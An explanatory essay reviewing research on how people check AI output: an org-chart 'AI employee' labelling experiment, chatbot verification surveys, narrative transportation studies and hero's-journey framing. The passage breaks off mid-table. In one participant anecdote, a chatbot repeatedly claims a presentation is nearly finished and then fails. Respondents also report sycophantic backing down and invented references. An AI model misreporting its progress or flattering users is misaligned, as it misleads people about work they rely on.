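Wiles and three researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, most of them American. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart. About a week later, 857 of the respondents took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. The fullest figures come from a March 2026 draft that the team marked as preliminary. Krass reports the same main result in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

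Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers read job descriptions, and finance managers read budget documents. One group was told that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. A second group was told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organizational chart. A third group was told that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who had also been in the job for six months.

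The main measure of accuracy, called F1, combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) with recall (the share of the planted errors that the manager flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a set of documents contains 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, the manager's precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47.

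Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The results looked different when the team split managers by whether their companies list AI agents on a chart.

| Measure | No AI on chart: tool label | No AI on chart: change with "AI employee" | AI on chart: tool label | AI on chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
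| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 62% | +1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

In companies with AI on the organisation chart, accuracy fell by about 16% and requests for further review rose by about 44%, compared with results under the tool label. Krass reports that when an AI agent named Kevin makes an error, people in one manager's organisation ask why Kevin made a mistake.

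The managers' confidence in signing off the documents did not detectably change. This fits the idea that the label affected who felt responsible without changing their opinions of the work. Wiles told Dunham that managers do not necessarily think the AI's work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job".

Delegation cannot fully explain the result, because accuracy did not fall when the author was Alex the human. For the same reason, managers probably did not check ALEX-3 less merely because six months in the job suggested a good record. One possible reason for the difference is that reviewing a junior colleague's work also trains the colleague. Managers were about 8 percentage points more willing to coach the author when they believed it was a human than when they had used a tool, but the AI employee label did not produce a similar increase.

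### Passing the work on

The rules of the experiment gave many managers good reason to make the extra requests for review, though Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, describes them as buck-passing. Managers who requested a second review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. On average, managers in the tool group caught 41%. In companies with AI on the org chart, the AI employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice under these rules by about 17 percentage points. This increase is partly automatic, since asking more often is the right choice for people who miss most of the errors.

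Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about the newest version of the study, notes that the team did not observe the later review or the final quality of the documents. A rough calculation shows why this matters. In companies with AI on the org chart, managers caught 37% of the errors under the tool label and about 30% under the AI employee label. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and half of the documents get a second review under the tool label, compared with 72% under the AI employee label. Managers and second reviewers together would then catch about 49% of the errors under either label, though the AI employee label would take more of the reviewers' time. If the second reviewer is also less careful on seeing ALEX-3's name and catches only 30%, the total under the AI employee label would drop to 45%.

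### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen per cent

Many readers will know this study from simplified accounts. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice of the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers who found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither mentions that the effect appeared only in a subgroup, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents it as general. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that there was no general effect and that the drop appeared only in a subgroup. Dunham reports both points too, but puts the drop at 16%. Heil gives 17%, from the newest version.

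The differences between these percentages matter little and may come from revisions to the analysis or from the choice of measure. In the March draft, the subgroup's F1 fell by 16%, but the share of errors caught fell by about 19%. Failing to mention that the result applies only to a subgroup matters much more. For all managers together, the share of errors caught fell by less than one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 4. A general fall of 18% would be more than 7 points, which is outside that interval.

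The subgroup result rests on few people. Only 713 managers submitted documents that the team could score, and if 23% of them worked at companies with AI on the chart, that subgroup had about 55 managers per label. The label's effect on F1 differed by 0.084 between the two kinds of company, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence for a shift in responsibility is weaker, reaching statistical significance only at the 10% level. Heil adds that the team had not registered this split in advance as its primary one, and researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find an effect by chance.

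Some features of the study also support the result. Accuracy, requests for review and responsibility all moved in the directions the theory predicts, although the same managers supplied all three measures. The same pattern did not appear when the team split the sample by daily AI use, by whether the company was in technology, or by company size. Each manager saw a randomly assigned label, so a difference between labels within the subgroup can be attributed to the label.

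Companies were not randomly assigned to put AI on their organization charts. Those that did were larger, and their responding managers were less senior on average, so adding ALEX-3 to another company's chart might have no effect. The result justifies repeating the experiment with several hundred managers from companies that list AI on their charts, but it can't support a general estimate of the harm from calling AI an employee.

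### From an employee below to a mentor above

ALEX-3 worked for the managers who reviewed its drafts. The experiment did not test a role such as mentor, which is senior to the person being advised, and there are reasons to expect that such a role could lead to either more or less checking.

Users might check an AI's work even less when it is cast as a mentor. Managers are expected to review their subordinates' work, but students are seldom responsible for reviewing their teacher's. If people shift responsibility to whoever holds a role, they would probably shift more of it to someone whose role is to know better. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers under an AI that acted as a manager, for whom complying became the default and deviating had negative consequences. The workers had also lost contact with the human managers and colleagues who used to answer their questions and negotiate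 exceptions. But those systems coordinated the work of many people, so ignoring an instruction could disrupt a colleague's day, whereas ignoring a mentor app has very little consequence for the user.

The opposite prediction is that casting the AI as a mentor might keep the user's sense of responsibility intact, because the user has to carry out the advice. An employee, by contrast, hands over a finished document for approval. The user who takes a mentor's advice sits the exam or takes the job, usually with no second reviewer to pass the decision to. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) goes further and proposes that employees feel more responsible for a bad outcome when they work with an AI than with a human colleague. Its participants imagined approving loan applications with one or the other, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The ALEX-3 experiment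 offers little support for this hypothesis. Managers assigned themselves 59% of the responsibility when the AI was labeled a tool and 56% when the author was human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People can also be responsible for an outcome without being responsible for checking the advice behind it. Most patients leave the dose of a prescription to the doctor, even though they live with the consequences. The first prediction is therefore somewhat more plausible for subjects in which users feel like patients, such as medicine or law, while the second is more plausible where they already consider themselves competent.

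Institutional backing may matter as much as rank. The AI employee label affected managers only at companies that had given AI agents a formal place. A "mentor" in an app store has no institution behind it, and users may dismiss the title as advertising. A school that puts an AI tutor on the timetable, or an employer that assigns every new recruit an AI coach, makes the role official. If the result carries over to guides at all, it should appear first in such schools and workplaces. An experimenter could test this by planting errors in a tutor's explanations, varying its title, and comparing schools that have officially adopted an AI tutor with those that have not.

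### What people check in everyday use

Outside work, most people who use a chatbot have no chart to consult and no colleague to review its answers. To study how these users check answers, researchers have read conversation records and asked the users themselves.

In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, the assistants invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of their answers, but wrote out a web address in only 1.33%.

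In these records, users generally asked for support (checking) and disputed answers (challenging) more often when the assistant appealed to authority or expressed uncertainty. Uncertainty was the only feature associated more with checking than with challenging across the whole collection, and the difference was small. When people were seeking information, refusals and visible reasoning were associated more with challenging. These associations don't establish that the wording caused the reactions, because questions about disputed matters may lead an assistant to hedge and cite authorities and may also make users more inclined to argue.

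Users questioned answers more in some conversations than in others. Those who had questioned one answer seemed more likely to question the next, but this tendency was much smaller once the researchers accounted for differences between conversations. The subject or the person may therefore matter more than whether the user has already questioned an answer.

Chat logs do not show clicks or searches in other windows, and Biswas and Lin could analyse an answer only if the user replied to it. Their data therefore omit people who read a dose, closed the chat and took the pills, as well as people who thought the dose absurd and never returned. The logs also do not record who users thought was responsible for checking, so researchers cannot use them to test Wiles and colleagues' explanation.

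Researchers can use surveys to ask about checking they cannot observe. In Pyae's survey of frequent users, 67% said they double-check information before acting on it, and only 37% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. Respondents said they became suspicious after errors in mathematics, invented references and confident wrong answers. Some also distrusted a chatbot that apologised and backed down as soon as they complained, which suggests that sycophancy can make users wary when they notice it.

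Pyae interprets checking as a routine, like proofreading, that people keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot. One participant reported usually trusting the answers but always checking them. The correlation between trust and checking was near zero (0.01), but it changed to −0.12 (95% interval −0.28 to 0.04) when Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every scaled question. Trusting users may therefore check slightly less.

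People may also check less than they claim. In the ALEX-3 study, 66% of managers at companies with AI on the org chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other companies. Yet they were the group whose accuracy fell when the author was described as an AI employee.

### Errors weighed against gains

People may notice a chatbot's errors and decide to accept them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily users. The participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Most participants felt that AI had given them more agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself. This feeling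 often outweighed concerns about accuracy.

Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, discovered only after a long conversation that a key figure in some investment advice was false. He laughed it off and did not become more cautious, explaining that he had never had any trust to break.

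Sal's case shows that a person can have little trust in a chatbot and still do little checking. But continuing to use a chatbot after an error is not necessarily overreliance. Teddy, a salesman, accepted a small chance of error when a mistake would do little damage, which is a sensible way to decide what to check. The study also recruited active users, so it probably missed people who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. The gains are the participants' own estimates, and the researchers, some of whom work at Google, acknowledge that they may be partly illusory.

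One participant, Angela, cast her chatbot as a guide without any help from its maker. She was working several jobs and had recently lost a parent. She called the chatbot her "advisor", "big sister", nutritionist and personal trainer, and consulted it about grief, diet, a partner and an abusive manager. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unpredictable lives tended to use AI in more sensitive areas and to report larger gains. The people most likely to want a guide may therefore be those with the fewest friends or relatives to offer a second opinion.

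Participants who doubted their own judgement often deferred more to the AI, and sometimes blamed themselves when things went wrong. Lila berated herself for spending so long revising work emails with ChatGPT, yet she believed whatever it produced was much better than her own writing. At companies that put AI on the organisation chart, managers who believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts assigned less responsibility to themselves and caught fewer errors. Lila, by contrast, took the blame and still deferred, because she did not think she was good enough to correct the AI. Reminding users like her that they are responsible for the result would probably make them feel worse without helping them find mistakes.

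## How absorption in a story weakens objections to it

People who doubt their own judgement, as Lila did, have a reason not to argue with a chatbot. Confident people may also argue less when they are absorbed in a story, a state called narrative transportation. If absorption reduces counterarguing, which is thinking of objections to a message while receiving it, users could object less to advice that an assistant presents as part of a storyline than to the same advice given plainly. However, nearly all the evidence comes from people who read or watched a finished story.

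### What absorption is supposed to do

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with part of it and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, built a theory of persuasion on this comparison. They describe absorption as a combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling, all focused on the events of the story. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room and, more importantly, may not think of facts that contradict the story.

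Green and Brock expected absorption in a story to weaken objections to it. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and need extra effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader is reluctant to stop and make that effort. Stories also tend to imply beliefs without stating them, which leaves fewer claims to dispute.

A story might also persuade because its events can feel like the reader's own experience, or because readers who grow fond of a character may give more weight to what the character believes. Neither requires the reader to object less, so absorbed readers may agree with a story without having failed to argue with it.

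Someone absorbed in a story may think as hard as someone weighing an argument, so absorption is also different from laziness. The absorbed person thinks about what will happen to the characters, while the person weighing an argument brings in opinions and knowledge from elsewhere. Green and Brock found almost no correlation (0.09) between absorption and how much people enjoy thinking.

Later research suggests that absorbed readers are less cut off from the real world than earlier work implied. In *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field, Green and Appel (2024) describe experiments in which attention varied during a film and was most focused at moments of suspense. In another study, people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world, which gave them some material for objections. But the personal memories that a story calls up tend to agree with it,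 and absorption may break down when a reader's experience contradicts the story.

### The scale

Green and Brock measured absorption by having readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7 after finishing a story, for a total score between 15 and 105. Eleven of the statements apply to any story and cover things such as whether readers could easily picture the events, wanted to learn how the story ended, or found their minds wandering (which lowers the score). The other four concern readers' mental images of particular characters or things in the story.

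Green and Brock used "Murder at the Mall" for most of their research. The story is adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. To check that scores on the scale vary with the story, they wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles. Among 38 students, the murder story scored an average of 73.94 and the clown story 62.31.

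The scale relies on readers' own reports, and someone who liked a story's message might remember being more absorbed than they were. One of its 15 statements is that the story's events have changed the reader's life, which overlaps with the effect that absorption is supposed to explain.

### Circling the false notes

In the first experiment, 97 students read the murder story and answered questions on related beliefs, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. Green and Brock split the students at the median absorption score. The more absorbed half thought violence more likely (11.35 versus 10.26 on an index of two questions with eight options each). They were also more in favour of restricting patients' freedom, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Absorption was the same whether the students believed they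 were reading a newspaper report or fiction.

The second experiment, with 69 students, came closest to measuring objections. After answering all the other questions, the students went back through the story and circled its "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.13 passages, and the less absorbed half circled 10.52. Counted in lines of text, the averages were 6.71 and 17.22. Students who enjoy thinking circled no more than others.

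This result fits the theory, but it doesn't show much about whether absorbed readers miss mistakes. The story was based on real events, and Green and Brock had not planted any errors in it. A student who circled ten sound sentences instead of four was more suspicious without being a better judge of the story. Finding the story implausible could also have made students less absorbed, rather than the reverse.

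In their first three experiments, Green and Brock compared readers who happened to be more absorbed with those who were less absorbed. In the second, they tried to change absorption by telling some students to imagine themselves as the older sister and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, but the instructions had no reliable effect. Several students looking for hard words said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten their task. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the instruction to imagine being the sibling again made no difference. The links between absorption and belief in these experiments could therefore reflect temperament or existing opinions. Existing opinions are a less likely explanation, because in a separate study of 50 people, the beliefs they had reported five to nine weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed they became.

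Randomly assigned reading instructions changed absorption only in the fourth experiment, which had 258 participants and a less gripping story. In the story, a boy and his dog drift on an ice floe without food, each resists the urge to kill the other, and a plane rescues them. This time, Green and Brock made the students confirm that they had understood their instructions. Looking for hard words lowered absorption from 63.81 to 58.97 and agreement with the story's lessons about loyalty and friendship from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so it raised agreement less than half as much among those looking for hard words as among ordinary readers.

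This is good evidence that how people read a story affects how much it changes their beliefs. But looking for hard words also made students remember slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for this with a recognition test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. They also report the circling of false notes only for the second experiment, which was too small to test whether a lack of objections explained the change in belief. They proposed that absorption changes beliefs by weakening objections, but they did not test that whole sequence.

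### What many studies show together

Researchers have since statistically combined the results of many such studies in meta-analyses. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, cite an average correlation of 0.32 between absorption and beliefs or attitudes that match the story. The average in a second meta-analysis was 0.33. A correlation of this size means that absorption accounts for about a tenth of the differences between people's beliefs.

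The average effect on objections is smaller. Stories prompt less counterarguing than other messages, with a correlation of −0.13, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Absorption itself correlates at −0.15 with resistance to persuasion, a broader measure that includes counterarguing.

By a rough calculation, these weaker objections could explain less than a third of the link between absorption and belief. Among American adults in research by Xu and colleagues, the correlation between counterarguing and support for a message's proposals was −0.66. Multiplying this by −0.15, the correlation between absorption and objections, gives about 0.10, compared with the correlation of 0.32 between absorption and belief. The figures come from different studies and none of them establishes a cause, but they suggest that absorbed people agree with stories largely for reasons other than a failure to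 object.

Correlations of this kind compare people who were more and less absorbed, so they don't establish what stories cause. In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) pooled 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants, all using film, television or audio. In 63 of them, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. The stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations in the intended direction, intentions by 0.30, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21. Effects measured after a delay were about as large as immediate ones, but effects tended to be smaller in real-world settings than in laboratories and online.

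The other 14 comparisons tested a story against a non-story message with equivalent content. The stories did slightly better on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Fourteen comparisons are too few to rule out a modest advantage for stories, but most of a story's persuasive effect may come from content that a plain message could also deliver. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Similarly, a storyline in a language course could expose learners to more of the assistant's mistakes by keeping them coming back, without making any single mistake harder to notice.

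An average close to zero could also hide an effect that is important for overreliance. Green and Appel describe research by Krause and Rucker, who found that stories reduce the attention people give to arguments. Their results suggest that a story makes a weak argument more persuasive, but strong arguments may be more persuasive as plain facts. If advice works the same way, a storyline would make people follow more bad advice and less good advice, and their overall agreement might not change.

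### One story, three audiences

Averages also hide differences between audiences. Xu and colleagues gave three groups of Americans the same two messages in favour of public spending on childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find care they can afford. The other made the case without characters or a plot. Participants rated how absorbed they were and how much they counterargued, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

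| Sample | Absorption: story / plain message | Counterarguing: story / plain message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults roughly matching the US population | 5.07 / 5.21 | 3.05 / 2.83 |
| 297 state legislators | 4.81 / 4.82 | 3.45 / 2.93 |
| 500 adults from a website for research volunteers | 5.30 / 4.95 | 2.63 / 2.73 |

Only the volunteers found the story more absorbing than the plain message, as the theory predicts, and even they did not object to it significantly less. The legislators objected to the story more, and it made them less willing to promote the policies. The broad sample of adults found it slightly less absorbing and also objected to it more. The story still increased support among adults in this sample who had opposed the policies, even though absorption and reduced objections were the two mechanisms that were supposed to make it persuasive.

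The researchers kept the texts and questions the same, so differences between the audiences probably explain the results, though timing may have contributed. The volunteers were younger than the other groups and mostly Democrats, and they took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools and childcare centres. Legislators in most states were debating childcare policy when they were studied, so they may have had objections ready. Many experiments on AI assistants also use volunteers from such websites, and their results may not carry over to the wider public.

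The team had reworded the absorption scale to refer to a "message" so that everyone could answer it, and the plain message scored around 5 out of 7 in every sample. That message had no plot to be absorbed in, so part of its score must have come from ordinary interest. A high score after a conversation with an assistant would likewise leave it unclear how much the user was absorbed in a story and how much they were simply interested.

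### When a language model explains itself

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether a language model's explanations change what people do with its predictions. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases. Half decided whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group saw only this. The other three also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

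No style of explanation improved accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, although people took longer to decide after reading it. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, so people became less able to tell the two apart.

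The unchanged accuracy does not show whether the extra reliance was harmful. Suppose the model is right in 14 cases out of 20, and an explanation raises agreement with both right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points. The average person then gains 0.4 of a correct answer (14 × 0.05 − 6 × 0.05). With 80 people per style, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. A large enough rise in agreement with wrong predictions would have cancelled the gain or turned it into a loss.

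The experiment also doesn't show that absorption was responsible. Marusich and colleagues call the explanations narratives because they are connected prose rather than a chart or a list of factors. A paragraph arguing that a student will pass because she studies hard and is rarely absent includes a person and some causes, but hardly any events. Readers may have followed the model more because it gave reasons, or because fluent reasons made it seem competent. The result is a reason for caution about confident explanations in general, which a mentor persona would produce often if it explained every suggestion.

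On ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, trained software on 620 posts and comments that annotators had rated for storytelling, then used it to score 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. Comments that scored one standard deviation higher for storytelling had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for comment length and differences between users. For a typical comment, this would raise the chance from roughly 1.1% to 1.8%.

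The software also rated separate features of each story. Curiosity, created by holding back details of past events, had the strongest link with success. Each increase of one standard deviation in curiosity was associated with 82% higher odds of success, compared with 16% higher odds for suspense and 11% lower odds for surprise. A clear sequence of events and well-defined characters mattered much less than curiosity. This pattern fits the idea that holding readers' attention helps persuade them, but nobody measured how absorbed the readers were. People who tell stories on the forum may also have relevant experience, which is a good reason to believe them. Two earlier analyses of ChangeMyView found weaker links between storytelling and persuasion, or hardly any.

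The forum is also an unusual setting for studying weakened objections, because its users have asked to hear the other side and usually explain why a comment convinced them. A delta may therefore mark an objection that somebody answered well rather than one weakened by absorption in a story.

### Facts and lessons

Absorption may affect some kinds of advice more than others. Green and Appel describe experiments by Marsh and Fazio in which people read stories containing false facts, such as that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers repeated such errors in a later quiz, even when warned that the stories might contain mistakes. But Fazio and colleagues found that absorption was unrelated to how many false facts people picked up. They also found that people gave more wrong answers after reading false facts in lists than in stories.

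Green and Appel suggest that absorption matters more for beliefs that follow from a story's events than for claims stated in it. If they are right, a wrong drug dose would be no more believable in a story than in a plain list. A story could do more to make an unstated lesson believable, for instance when a career assistant describes a worker who resigned without savings and did well. The user has no explicit claim to check, and may come away believing that resigning is usually wise.

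Correcting such a lesson afterwards may not be enough. In a study by Green and Donahue, people read a story and then learned that it was false. They thought badly of an author who had deceived them, but their attitudes had still moved in the story's direction. A notice at the end of a chat saying that the assistant can make mistakes is a much weaker correction than being told the whole story was untrue.

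### From the page to the chat

Many conversations with an assistant contain no story. Researchers generally expect a story to have characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that connect those events. A list of ten job interview tips has none of these, even if the assistant calls itself a mentor or the app's opening screen uses the word "journey". Green and Appel advise against applying transportation to lists of arguments or short texts without connected events, and suggest using concepts such as attention or interest instead.

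When a chat contains a story, the back-and-forth keeps interrupting it. In one experiment that Green and Appel review, people were less absorbed in a video when they could hear other participants' videos and five unrelated messages appeared on the screen. In another, counting how often a certain number appeared on the screen reduced absorption if people did it while reading, but not if they began after the story ended. A chatbot user has to stop after every reply and decide what to type, often with work open in another window. Users who want help with a task may be more like the students looking for hard words than like people reading for pleasure.

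Other features of a chat may favour absorption. A meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues, summarised by Green and Appel, found that stories had stronger effects when they were received by one person rather than a group, and when they had a commercial purpose. Writing part of the story could also hold a user's attention, though the usual absorption scale does not fit this case. *The As-If Machine* (2026), in which participants wrote their own stories with suggestions from an AI, changed "reading" to "writing" in one statement and dropped the statements about named characters. It also asked how the story "progressed" instead of how it "ended", since the story had no fixed ending. After such changes, a score of 5 for a chat may not mean the same as a 5 for a short story, partly because someone who is "mentally involved" while writing may simply be working hard.

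Believing that an AI wrote a story can also reduce absorption. Messingschlager and Appel told some readers that an AI had written a short story and others that a person had. Readers who were told it was an AI were less absorbed in contemporary fiction, but the label made no difference for science fiction. Users of an assistant know from the start that an AI is telling the story, so findings from stories by human authors may overstate how absorbed they become.

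A chatbot user can also say what seems wrong and get an answer, which a reader of Nuland's book can't do. If the user has no objections at the end of the chat, absorption may have kept them from forming any, or the assistant may have answered the ones they raised, well or badly. A questionnaire given after the chat can't distinguish between these possibilities. When the assistant is a character in the story, a user could stay absorbed while arguing with it, since absorbed readers sometimes argue with characters whose behaviour they think harmful.

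Assistants can persuade people without telling a story. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. This result did not differ significantly between single messages and conversations, though an analysis of seven studies could easily miss such a difference. Most of the messages were arguments about politics or health. The one study that tested storytelling by ChatGPT did not find it better than human writers. If users accept more of what a mentor persona tells them, the quality of its arguments is therefore at least as plausible a cause as absorption in a story.

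To test whether absorption plays a part, an experimenter could give two groups the same advice from the same assistant, with and without a storyline, and plant errors in it. After the chat, users would mark whatever seemed false to them, as Green and Brock's students did, and the experimenter could check their marks against the planted errors. The experimenter would also record which advice users followed and vary absorption within the storyline group. Reviews might work better for this than a distracting task, which uses up the attention people need for checking. Green and Appel report that people become more absorbed in the same story if they read a favourable review beforehand. The review would have to praise the storytelling without mentioning the advice, because a reputation for good advice could lead users to check less, however absorbed they were.

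## Stories in which the user is the hero and the assistant the guide

When an assistant tells a story about its user, the plot concerns the user's own job, health or marriage, and the user may go on to do what comes next in the story. People who read "Murder at the Mall" had nothing to act on after they finished it.

When people read a story about themselves, their memories fill in scenes that a novelist would have to describe. If a career assistant tells a user that they have always had to find their own way, the user will probably remember times when that was true. The sentence then seems insightful, although it fits nearly everyone. But people also know their own lives well, so they can spot false details that they would miss in a story about a stranger.

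The user also helps write the story. When someone tells an assistant "I think I was meant to do this" and the reply builds on that premise, the reply does not look like an outside claim that needs checking. The assistant's advice then becomes the next step in the story, and the user has to follow it for the story to continue. A user who had asked whether the plan was sound would expect to weigh the answer instead.

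Criticism from other people can come to look like one of the hero's trials. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what the user loses when this happens:

odds that a plan is unsound after an objection = odds before × (chance of the objection if the plan is unsound / chance of the objection if it is sound)

Suppose a user thinks their business plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and shows it to an accountant who objects to 80% of unsound plans and 20% of sound ones. If the accountant objects, the odds that the plan is unsound should rise to 4 to 1. But a user who believes that timid people object to every great plan might put the chance of an objection at 80% whether or not the plan is sound. The objection then leaves the odds even, however carefully the user listened to it. If the user believes that great plans attract more objections than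 bad ones, criticism will make them more confident in the plan.

### Benefits of a heroic life story

People can benefit from retelling their lives as a hero's journey. In *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero’s Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, Rogers, Chicas and colleagues (2023) reduced Campbell's plot to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy. They wrote prompts that help people find each element in their own past, and a final prompt about how they might see themselves as a hero on an epic journey. Control groups answered a similar number of prompts about everyday matters, such as two noticeable items in their homes.

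In one experiment with 381 online workers, those who retold their lives this way rated them as more meaningful than the control group did (5.14 against 4.83, or 0.22 standard deviations). Another experiment, with 449 people, tested the elements and the heroic role together and separately. Ratings of meaning averaged 5.73 for people who did both, 5.49 for those who only described episodes of themselves as an "epic hero", 5.46 for those who only answered the prompts about the elements, in random order, and 5.20 for the control group. The full exercise was significantly better than the control task but not significantly better than either half, so the evidence that people need the whole plot in order is weak.

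The participants gave these ratings soon after an exercise that encouraged them to think well of themselves, and the control task was duller. The exercise also asked them to say who had helped them in the past, which is quite different from asking them to trust an adviser who is still giving instructions.

In the experiment most relevant to overreliance, Rogers and colleagues gave 275 people a pattern-finding task after the writing task. Participants copied strings of letters that secretly followed certain rules, then saw 30 new strings, half of which followed the same rules, and picked those that seemed to fit the pattern. People who had retold their lives as a hero's journey picked 12.33 strings on average, compared with 11.07 in the control group. Their accuracy score, which subtracts wrong choices from right ones, was almost the same (3.58 against 3.46). These averages work out to about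 8.0 right and 4.4 wrong choices in the hero's journey group, compared with 7.3 right and 3.8 wrong in the control group.

The heroic retelling made people more likely to see patterns in letter strings, but no better at telling real patterns from false ones. Rogers and colleagues reply that events in life seldom have a true meaning that people could get wrong, and that finding meaning in them is good for people. This is reasonable for grief or a lost job, but not for a drug interaction or a mathematical proof, where a user who sees a connection can be mistaken. Judging letter strings is very different from judging advice, though, and nobody has shown that the same tendency makes people accept an assistant's errors.

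In their last experiment, 267 people described their most important personal problem and did one of the writing tasks the next day. Those who wrote the heroic version were more inclined to see the problem positively (5.12 against 4.82) and reported more resilient ways of coping with it (5.60 against 5.22). The researchers had predicted this because a hero expects obstacles and may even need them. This attitude helps a patient through a painful course of treatment. It could hurt an inventor when several engineers have found the same flaw, because the flaw is evidence about the plan as well as a setback. The prompt about challenges gives "a nemesis/rival or negative event" as examples, and an inventor could easily cast a competent critic as the nemesis or rival.

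Stories about other people can also increase confidence. In *Empowering Stories*, Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018) had 77 people read or watch excerpts from Disney stories. Some got scenes from *Pocahontas*, *Merida* and *Beauty and the Beast* in which the heroines overcome adversity and stand up to others. The rest got scenes from *Cinderella*, *Rapunzel* and *Snow White* in which the heroines are passive and submissive. Participants rated their ability to handle difficult situations at least a week before the excerpts and again afterwards. The stories influenced these beliefs among people who were strongly absorbed in them. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how absorbed readers were, and the results suggested that absorption and identification with the heroine both helped to raise readers' belief in their own control.

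Users who believe more strongly in their own control may be readier to tell the assistant that it is wrong, but they may also press on with a plan that it should never have endorsed. The way the story divides the work probably matters too. Pocahontas acts for herself, whereas in the familiar tale Cinderella gets to the ball because her fairy godmother arranges everything. An app that calls its user the hero can still have the assistant arrange everything, as the godmother does.

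### Writing one's own future with an AI

The two experiments in *The As-If Machine*, with 1,007 and 894 people, are more like a conversation with an assistant. Each participant filled in a form about their circumstances, and a language model used it to write the opening of a story about them. Participants then continued the story, and whenever they paused, the system suggested a few words that they could accept or ignore. In the first experiment's story, the participant learned they would have to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their day.

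The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert's story on the same subject, or to write with the same system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt and what they thought of the policies. The table shows the advantage of the personalised story in standard deviations.

| Compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: attitudes |
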